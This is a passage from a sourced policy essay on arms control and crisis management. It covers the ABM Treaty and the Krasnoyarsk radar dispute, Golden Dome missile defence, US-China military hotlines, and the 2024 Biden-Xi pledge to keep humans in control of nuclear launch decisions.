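The strictest rules concerned radars. A defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build and are impossible to hide, so a ban on them would give the other side years of warning of a violation. Interceptors, by contrast, could be made quickly and in secret. Early-warning radars were a problem because a country needs them to detect an attack, but one deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. Article VI let each side build new ones only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. The State Department (1972) explained in its letter sending the treaty to Nixon that this would minimise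 their usefulness for defending the interior.

Each side verified the other's compliance by national technical means, its own satellites and sensors. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding what those satellites were looking for. Verification could work without inspectors because the limits applied to things a satellite could see, an advantage that negotiators trying to limit AI do not have.

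Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission because a satellite photograph can show a building without showing what it is for. Delegations from the two countries could raise doubts and offer explanations there in private. The commission could also discuss amendments, but it had no power to rule on disputes. According to an American government account reproduced in Russian Life (2008), whenever Washington raised a question in the early years, either the activity stopped or further information removed the concern. That account comes from officials defending the treaty, and it gives no similar summary of Soviet complaints.

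### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It faced across Soviet territory towards a coast thousands of kilometres away. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

Soviet officials knew this was false. In a December 1986 note, Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site for convenience. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* noted that a legal site with the same coverage would have been in the far north-east of Siberia, where the climate would have made the station very hard to build and run.

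The Soviets did not admit this for almost three more years. They stopped construction in October 1987 as a gesture of goodwill. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the following July their chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would keep to the treaty for another nine or ten years. He still denied any violation. Moscow was asking for a major concession in return for ending something it had already promised not to do, because President Ronald Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 in the hope of stopping missiles from space.

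Moscow also complained that the United States was replacing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with modern ones. The complaint had some basis, because the State Department had told Nixon in its 1972 letter that Article VI would prevent new early-warning radars in third countries, though existing ones could stay. The two governments disagreed over whether the work was modernisation, as Washington claimed, or new construction.

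The two sides' five-yearly review of the treaty in August 1988 ended in a public dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Americans declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled the radar. They also considered calling the radar a material breach, which would have given them legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

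In private, both governments were trying to resolve the dispute. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed turning the radar station into an international space centre, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In the department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, advisers to Secretary of State George Shultz judged that the likeliest solution was for the Soviets to dismantle the radar and reuse what they could, while the two governments issued a joint statement on the treaty.

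The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave way in September 1989 and promised to dismantle the station unconditionally. That month Shevardnadze told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar and that its builders had chosen the site to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began dismantling the station the following spring.

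Satellite photographs clearly showed the radar's position and direction, which the treaty's wording restricted. The two governments could have argued indefinitely about the radar's purpose. Even prominent American supporters of the treaty, including McNamara and its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, called the radar a violation, whereas a rule based on purpose would probably have divided them.

The two sides argued over the radar in the Commission but did not settle the matter there. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and the Americans would not sign one while the radar stood. The United States kept observing the ABM Treaty in the meantime, because the radar alone could not defend the Soviet Union. Abandoning the treaty over a misplaced radar would also have freed the Soviets from its limits on interceptors.

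### Was it a bad bargain?

Critics objected first that a government's most basic task is to protect its people, and the treaty deliberately left both countries' people exposed so that neither government would attack. Reagan asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them.

It would be, if a defence could do it. But in the example above even perfect interceptors let through 800 of 1,000 missiles. A government also has to consider whether a shield makes war more likely. A shield that saved a fifth of the people who would otherwise die in a war would still increase deaths on average if it raised the chance of war by more than a quarter, say from 4% to over 5%. Nobody can measure such a change. Reagan's supporters could answer that a much better shield would still save lives on average, but no system that the two countries could build at the time came close to being that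 good.

The second objection is that the treaty did not stop the arms race. By common estimates, which vary with the counting rules, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By the mid-1980s they had roughly 11,000 and 10,000. The companion Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. In its letter, the State Department put land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and in the same letter the department assured Nixon that he could keep installing new missiles that carried several warheads each.

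The growth in warheads fits poorly with McNamara's theory. The Americans had developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm a Soviet defence, but warhead numbers kept rising after the treaty capped that defence at 100 interceptors, so something other than defences was driving them. Defenders of the treaty may be right that the growth came through a gap in the other agreement, and that both sides would have built even more if they had faced national shields. Multiple warheads also damaged crisis stability, because one missile could now destroy several silos.

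Critics doubted Soviet good faith as well. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1989) argued in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* that Soviet work on missile defence had barely slowed after 1972. Much of this work was legal, since the treaty allowed research and a defence of Moscow. But a country that continued its research could expand its defences faster if the treaty ended, which gave the Americans a reason to keep up their own research.

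The last objection, about new threats, has held up best. The treaty assumed two rivals with large arsenals. By the late 1990s North Korea was testing long-range missiles, and a defence too weak to matter against Russia's arsenal might well have stopped a handful of them. The only American site, in North Dakota, was badly placed for this, and the treaty forbade moving interceptors to Alaska. The two governments could have amended the treaty, but Russia feared that a small system would grow into a large one.

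### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and it left six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush cited the danger from terrorists and hostile states with missiles. American and Russian officials had spent much of the year discussing changes to the treaty without reaching agreement.

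No arms race followed, at least at first, though many supporters of the treaty had predicted one. In May 2002, during the notice period, the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550. The Americans built a defence of a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, too few to stop a large Russian attack.

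But the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Missiles with multiple warheads most reward striking first, because each is both a powerful threat and a tempting target. In 2018 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, unveiled new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to American defences. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian negotiators had tried and failed to get legally binding guarantees that those defences would not be aimed at Russia's strategic forces. Putin may have wanted the weapons anyway, for prestige or to please his arms industry. Still, a country planning 30 years ahead had to consider what the American system might become, and after 2002 no agreement limited that.

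New START expired on 5 February 2026. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) said this left the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. They mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August those six months were up. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a while, that Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, DeCamp (2026) quoted Putin's spokesman as saying in late September that a replacement would need long, expert negotiations.

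### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build a much larger defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks of every kind, including from Russia and China, and soon named it Golden Dome. Its most contentious part, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have forbidden even testing such satellites.

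The Pentagon's plan is narrower than the order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would give priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to finish a first stage by 2028, using existing equipment, and a second by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the interceptor satellites, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

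Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would do what Trump ordered. The Pentagon refused to brief the office on its plans, so the two figures probably describe different systems. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that the office's version would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. Missiles burn their engines for only three to five minutes, so satellites must be close by wherever a launch occurs. Each satellite would last about five years, and the total cost over twenty years would be $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. A rival could overwhelm the satellites for far less money by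 launching twenty missiles at once.

The Congressional Budget Office's version of the system includes 180 large ground-based interceptors as well as the satellites. The office found that even the full system "would be overwhelmed" by an all-out Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the project outright. But as the example showed, a shield that fails against a full attack may still work against the missiles left after a first strike. China has more reason to worry about this than Russia, because it has fewer missiles and fewer would survive.

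In May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate. *Golden Dome for America*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Russian and Chinese specialists saw the system as a greater threat to their countries' retaliatory forces than earlier American defences, but doubted that it would work. A second CSIS paper, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, argues that it is hard to imagine either country launching a massive first strike because Washington had decided to build a shield. That is surely right about the decision itself, but the danger would come later, in a crisis over something else, if Chinese leaders believed that waiting would leave them unable to retaliate.

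The first stage is easier to justify. If a small surprise strike could not kill the president, American leaders would have less reason to rush a decision. The original ABM Treaty permitted 100 interceptors around Washington for much the same purpose. Moscow and Beijing could accept such a defence if they knew it would not expand, but the United States has not promised to limit the second stage.

Congress may limit Golden Dome by withholding money. The administration asked for almost all of the programme's $17.5 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill that may never pass. In November, Senate appropriators cut the request in a draft bill and warned that relying on the special bill "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with earlier funds (DefenseScoop, 2026,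 *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). A few days later, the White House asked for $5 billion in the next stopgap spending bill and said production could not continue without it. The current stopgap runs out on 11 December (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

### Can a lawful exit break a duty?

Article XV of the ABM Treaty let either country leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its supreme interests. The departing country had to describe the events, but it alone decided whether they justified leaving. The United States met these requirements when it withdrew, so it broke no promise to Moscow, which had accepted the exit clause with the rest of the treaty.

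The duty not to expose other people to catastrophe did not depend on the ABM Treaty, so it continued after the treaty ended. A government can lawfully leave a treaty and still wrong those people if it makes war more likely without good reason or does nothing afterwards to reduce the danger.

The Americans also took the exit clause seriously in 1972. Two weeks before the signing, their delegation declared that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

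The 2002 withdrawal does not look like a clear breach of this wider duty. Bush had a real concern, Russia had resisted amendments for years, and both countries went on cutting their arsenals. A government also has a duty to protect its citizens from a small attack if it can. His successors' refusal to accept any limit on the growth of missile defences is harder to excuse. When the Senate approved New START, it stated that the treaty did not restrict American missile defences. If Golden Dome grows to the size Trump ordered, with no agreement to reassure the other side, the case that the United States is failing in its duty will be much stronger, even though Article XV allowed it to leave the ABM Treaty.

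New START ended because it reached its final date and its terms allowed no further extension, not because either side withdrew. Washington had a fair reason to be wary of Moscow's offer to keep the limits informally, since Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. But after Washington turned down the offer, both governments still had to find another way to limit the danger. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

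## Making crisis channels work between the United States and China

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Xi called for mechanisms to prevent crises and communicate during them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China and the United States already have several such mechanisms, the oldest dating from 1998. These have been easier to set up than to use in a crisis, because Beijing has more than once refused calls or cancelled talks just as one began.

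### What the two sides have on paper

| Tool | What it asks of each side | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' line, 1998 | Maintain a secure telephone link between the two presidents | Whether anyone answers |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Send officers to regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | How crews should behave when they meet |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Maintain a secure line between the defence ministries | Whether the person who answers commands any forces |
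| Notification memorandum, 2014 | Share information on military policy, invite observers to exercises, and review both every year | Everything else, since all of it is voluntary |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014 | Follow agreed safety rules when warships or military aircraft meet | Coast guards, and whether the encounter should happen at all |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) covers less than its name suggests. It is voluntary throughout, and either side can end it by written notice, although a report in Lincoln Daily News described the 2014 agreements as requiring each country to notify the other of major military activities, including exercises. One of its two original annexes covers briefings on speeches, white papers and other policy announcements. The other covers invitations to watch exercises,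 which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Neither annex calls for notice that a fleet is leaving port.

The yearly review is more demanding. Officers of about colonel's rank are supposed to exchange lists of the year's notices two weeks before they meet and then write a joint report. The memorandum schedules the review immediately before the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, so a government that cancels those talks also disrupts the review.

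Washington also wanted the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, a U.S. Pacific Command news summary noted in 2014. This would have resembled the US–Soviet agreement of 1988. The annexes the two militaries added in September 2015 covered other subjects. Defense Mirror's *China, US Sign Annexes On Military Crisis Reporting, Encounters In Air* (2015) reported that one dealt with "notification of military crisis", and Marine Link (2015) described formal rules for using the military hotline. China does not object to launch notices in principle. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) notes that China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia. In September 2024, Beijing also told Washington shortly before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, although it had no duty to.

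The rules for encounters come mostly from existing agreements. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) cites the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code that Pacific navies had approved that April. Under the air rules, added in 2015, crews should avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures, and should observe the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). A pilot whose mission is to drive another aircraft away could argue that almost any manoeuvre meets that standard.

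The rules for navies and pilots do not bind coast guards, which are responsible for much of the physical confrontation in the South China Sea. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 to develop norms for coast guards as well, but none existed six years later.

### The collision of April 2001

The leaders' line had an early test in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call from him for about a week.

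On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan, an island in southern China with a large naval base. The American aircraft was more than 75 miles from the island, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016). The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without clearance, and China detained its 24 crew members. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

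The maritime talks existed to prevent this kind of accident, and the Americans had already protested about close intercepts in December 2000. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said after the collision that Chinese fighters had intercepted 44 American reconnaissance flights in recent months, twice coming within ten feet. Some of the dangerous behaviour between the US and Soviet navies stopped when they exchanged complaints like these at their yearly reviews, but the close Chinese intercepts continued, perhaps because the Chinese objected to the flights themselves and saw no reason to make them easier.

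The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, could not get a meeting with a senior Chinese official until about twelve hours after the collision. The crew went home after eleven days, once Prueher had signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. Officers held a special session of the maritime talks that September, five months after the collision, which was too late to help. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that they had lost little by being slow to answer, since they got something close to an apology.

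### Agreeing on rules while the flights went on

For years, Beijing resisted rules for encounters. According to U.S. Pacific Command, Beijing thought such an agreement would imply a hostile relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. It changed its mind after both governments accepted that they would not settle their legal differences soon and could not let an accident wreck the relationship.

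A near miss in August 2014 also helped, when a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft near Hainan. The National Interest's *MOUs* credits the incident with pushing American officials to get results before Obama went to Beijing that November. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Chinese complained about spy flights during the negotiations, and the Americans answered that their missions in international airspace would continue. The two sides signed despite this disagreement.

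On 15 September 2015, the day of the first of two signatures on the new air rules, two Chinese JH-7 aircraft intercepted an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, whose crew called one of the manoeuvres unsafe. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015) dates the signatures to 15 and 18 September. The intercept is weak evidence that the rules failed to change how pilots flew, because the pilots had probably not seen the new text. The Pentagon also found no sign of a near collision, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015).

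### A call that got through

The best evidence that these channels can work comes from October 2020, when relations were very poor. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told Congress that intelligence had convinced him the Chinese feared an American attack. On 30 October he spoke to his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming. Earlier that week, American and Chinese officers had held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication.

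Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say whether Li believed Milley, or what China would have done without the call. Most public information about the call comes from the American side. But it fits what planners of such channels have in mind. One side noticed that the other was frightened for no good reason, knew whom to call, and reached him before anything happened. The fear had also built up quietly over weeks. The Chinese had no public insult to answer, so they could take the call without political damage at home.

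### The silence of 2022 and 2023

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing considers it part of China. The Chinese armed forces began large exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced countermeasures, which included cancelling the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the maritime talks and planned talks between theatre commanders, who run operations in each region. The ministry did not say that China was closing either telephone link. The two militaries therefore had working lines but almost no scheduled contact for well over a year.

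On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after the balloon had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

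That reasoning seems backwards to an American, since defence ministers most need to speak when the atmosphere is bad. But the day before the shootdown, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had similarly postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon. Postponing a visit is less dangerous than refusing an urgent call, though the difference may have looked small to Beijing.

Meetings between defence chiefs remained stalled that summer. China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing refused to let him meet Austin at a conference in Singapore in June unless Washington lifted them. During the conference, a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

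In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 coercive or risky intercepts of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten. This is one side's count, and it does not show how many flights passed without incident. The count began in the autumn of 2021, when the maritime talks were still going on, so it does not fit the idea that cutting off the talks caused the intercepts.

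Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Xi had already dismissed Li Shangfu, so American sanctions on him were no longer an obstacle. The top generals spoke by video in December, and the policy and maritime talks resumed in the first months of 2024. American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts after the summit. Since the drop began before the maritime talks resumed, Chinese pilots were probably following new orders. That suggests Beijing could have curbed the intercepts earlier if it had wanted to.

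### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

Chinese officials attribute most of these encounters to American choices. American ships and aircraft come to China's coast to gather intelligence, and Chinese ones rarely go to America's. In their view, a rule that makes surveillance safer mainly helps the side doing it. American officials say their Chinese counterparts compare such a rule to giving a seat belt to a driver who likes to speed. In Singapore in 2023, Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to keep away from other countries' waters.

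A legal dispute lies behind this. The law of the sea gives a coastal state rights over fishing and other resources out to 200 nautical miles. China says foreign forces may not spy on it within that zone, while the United States, like most maritime powers, says they may. The preamble to the 2014 encounter rules notes that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and that the United States follows the customary law reflected in the convention. Both statements are true, but they do not settle whether a surveillance aircraft may collect intelligence 75 miles from Hainan.

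China is right that the United States benefits more from safe encounters off China's coast. But American aircraft flew there for decades before the 2014 rules, and American negotiators said openly that the missions would continue whether or not China signed. Without the rules, China would face much the same flights and a greater risk of losing another pilot.

Beijing also treats talks as something it grants when the other side behaves well. It lists cancelling them among its countermeasures, alongside military exercises and sanctions. China can cancel talks quickly and with little harm to itself, and can resume them without losing face. If this works, it is because Washington worries more openly about an accident than Beijing does. Some Chinese strategists may also think that uncertainty makes American captains more careful. There is little sign of this in 2022 and 2023, when the Americans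 kept flying. But Biden made restoring the channels one of his main aims for the 2023 summit, so Beijing may well have decided that cancelling talks had worked.

A further explanation comes mostly from foreign specialists, because Chinese officials do not publicize it. In the Chinese armed forces, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and important decisions belong to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. A duty officer who answers a call from an American admiral may have no authority to say anything, so his safest course is to wait for instructions. The defence minister, the natural counterpart of the American defence secretary, has no operational command. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, said that the couple of times Americans had tried a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

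These explanations call for different remedies. If Beijing is withholding contact deliberately, only a political bargain will help, not a better telephone. If the duty officer has no authority to speak, the two militaries could agree on a short list of things he may say without asking permission, such as confirming that he has received a message and saying when someone will answer it. An outsider cannot tell from a single unanswered call which explanation is right. But in February 2023 the ministry declined openly and gave its reason, so that refusal was deliberate.

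### Why Washington wants the channels kept apart from politics

American officials argue that crisis channels should stay open through every quarrel. The two countries' large armed forces operate close together every day, so an accident is likely sooner or later, and the leaders will then need to talk whether or not they are on good terms. The US–Soviet naval reviews similarly continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

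The United States refuses to give up its flights near China's coast in exchange for talks. It says it operates wherever international law allows, and pulling back would concede a claim that other countries could copy. It also uses the flights to monitor Chinese forces, including around Taiwan, which it might have to help defend.

This position would be stronger if Washington had always followed it. Rumsfeld cut back military contacts with China after the 2001 collision and had his department approve them case by case. The agreements also have American critics. The Foreign Policy Research Institute objected that the air rules weaken international law. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst quoted by Marine Link, said the code for unplanned encounters could prevent only accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains.

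### Why it was easier with Moscow

Washington and Moscow were more evenly matched at sea. By 1972 their navies followed each other around the world, so each gave up some useful harassment and gained some safety. China long had no comparable fleet. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, saw some value in the 2014 memorandum because it treated the two militaries as equals although China's lagged well behind (Zhou 2015, *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*). Chinese warships now sail near Alaska and Guam, and as they go further from home, Beijing should find more use for rules that protect visiting ships. China may also want one rule abroad and another near its coast, as great powers often do.

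The Cuban missile crisis had also badly frightened the United States and the Soviet Union. China and the United States fought in Korea before China had nuclear weapons, and none of their later crises came as close to nuclear war. The crisis that should worry Chinese leaders most was with the Soviet Union in 1969. That March, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river, Soviet Premier Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, but the operator in Beijing refused to put him through and called him a revisionist. Fighting broke out again that summer, and Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike before Kosygin met the Chinese premier in September.

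Geography may matter most. American and Soviet ships usually met far from either country, in waters neither claimed, but American and Chinese forces meet in the South China Sea, near China's coast, and around Taiwan, where any encounter also bears on who is entitled to be there. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, so it could ignore such questions. The deliberate collisions of 1988 happened outside the high seas.

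### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The maritime talks have been steadier since 2023. A working group met in Shanghai in early April 2025, just as Trump announced his global tariffs, and the annual session took place that November after months of trade war. The working group met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to Global Times, about five months after Washington announced an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $11 billion. In 2022, by contrast, China cancelled the talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The change is encouraging, though in 2026 Xi was preparing to exchange visits with Trump and had good reason to avoid a break.

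Senior officers are also meeting more. In 2026 General Yang Zhibin, who commands China's forces opposite Taiwan, led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada, where it met with the Americans. Unlike a defence minister, Yang has authority over forces.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither side has said publicly what the memorandum would add to their five existing tools.

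The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the working group annual, but by Beijing's count this was its fourth meeting, six years after the first. Reporters later asked Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, about a possible visit by the American defence secretary. Chen said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues, as printed in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

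Progress seems to have been slow, and this time Beijing may not be the cause. In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that disagreements inside the US administration were holding up the memorandum, and that both sides hoped to finish it before the Shenzhen summit. The report relied on unnamed sources and reached the Russian magazine Profile second hand, so it deserves some caution. But the two sides evidently missed that deadline. Xinhua's text of the summit declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention the memorandum, and neither does China Military Online's account of that week's maritime talks, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). By early December neither government had announced a signature. They have held more meetings since September but have not set up a new channel.

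Observers disagree about the value of the meetings. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on military and working-level contact suggests an effort to make stability last beyond the two presidents. Magnier (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties*, had reported in June that analysts saw institutional channels shrinking and diplomacy relying too heavily on the leaders' rapport. The maritime talks support Wang's view, but if a channel stays open because the two presidents get along, its durability is largely untested until they fall out.

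### Telling a working channel from a nominal one

The time an urgent call takes to reach someone who can act on it is a much better measure of a crisis channel than the number of meetings, because both governments can hold friendly meetings whenever relations are good. In June 1967, Johnson's first reply to Kosygin took 72 minutes. In 1999, Clinton waited a week to speak with Jiang, and in 2001 the American ambassador waited about twelve hours for a meeting.

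Routine tests would help show why a call went unanswered. If Chinese and American operators tested their lines as often as the American and Russian risk reduction centres do, and a duty officer always answered, a failure to answer during a crisis would clearly be a political decision. Neither government publishes test records for these lines, but they could share the results privately, as the US and Soviet navies did with their complaints.

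The best sign that a crisis channel works is that meetings go ahead even when one side has a reason to cancel. By that measure, the maritime talks have improved, but contact between defence ministers is still fragile. In November 2024, Chinese Defence Minister Dong Jun refused to meet his US counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in Laos because of American arms sales to Taiwan, yet officers from the two countries held their annual maritime talks the same month. China may have wanted to protect the working-level talks, or it may have refused the ministers' meeting because that would attract more attention.

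A new memorandum would be most useful if it addressed the failures of 1999, 2001 and 2023. It could name an office on each side that must acknowledge an urgent message within an hour, even if the full answer takes longer. It could also commit each side to keeping that office working during a dispute, even if it suspends visits and formal talks in protest. Beijing would lose some leverage, so it might ask for something in return, most likely fewer American flights near Hainan.

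## Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch: the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

An officer can reasonably be given an hour to acknowledge a message about a collision off Hainan, but a president told that nuclear missiles are on their way might have ten minutes to decide what to do. Software may have produced most of the information he receives. Biden and Xi made a promise about that decision at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024.

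### One sentence from Lima

According to the summary the White House published that day, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They signed no joint text, but the Chinese government's separate account contained the same commitment. Chinese state television repeated it nearly two years later in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), which says, roughly translated, that the two heads of state confirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military uses of AI should develop in a careful and responsible way. The American text covers military AI in a separate sentence and adds that the two countries need to consider the risks.

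These differences are minor and matter less than the gaps the two versions share. In both, the text surrounding the nuclear promise mentions AI but the promise itself does not, so it seems to cover a crude automatic trigger as well as an advanced AI model. Neither version defines control, specifies who must have it, or requires either government to tell the other anything.

In a briefing transcribed by the White House, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He was concerned that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere". He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He called the sentence a step in nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help to avoid mistakes, as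 distinct from arms control, which limits weapons. He told a reporter that he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it out.

### How the wording got shorter

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. This wording covers the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding, as well as the steps taken to carry out the decision. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment.

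American and Chinese officials were then about to hold their first government talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to at their 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and, according to CCTV News, covered technical risks and global governance. That September, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the shorter sentence.

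At the Lima briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position. He replied only that the two sides had not reached this agreement at Woodside and now had. The narrower wording, which leaves out the steps before and after the decision, may have been easier for Xi to accept. Xi may also have preferred to agree on a sentence with the American president as an equal rather than sign a declaration that other governments had drafted.

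### Six steps from warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders, and authorise and carry out the use of nuclear weapons. Their work falls roughly into six steps.

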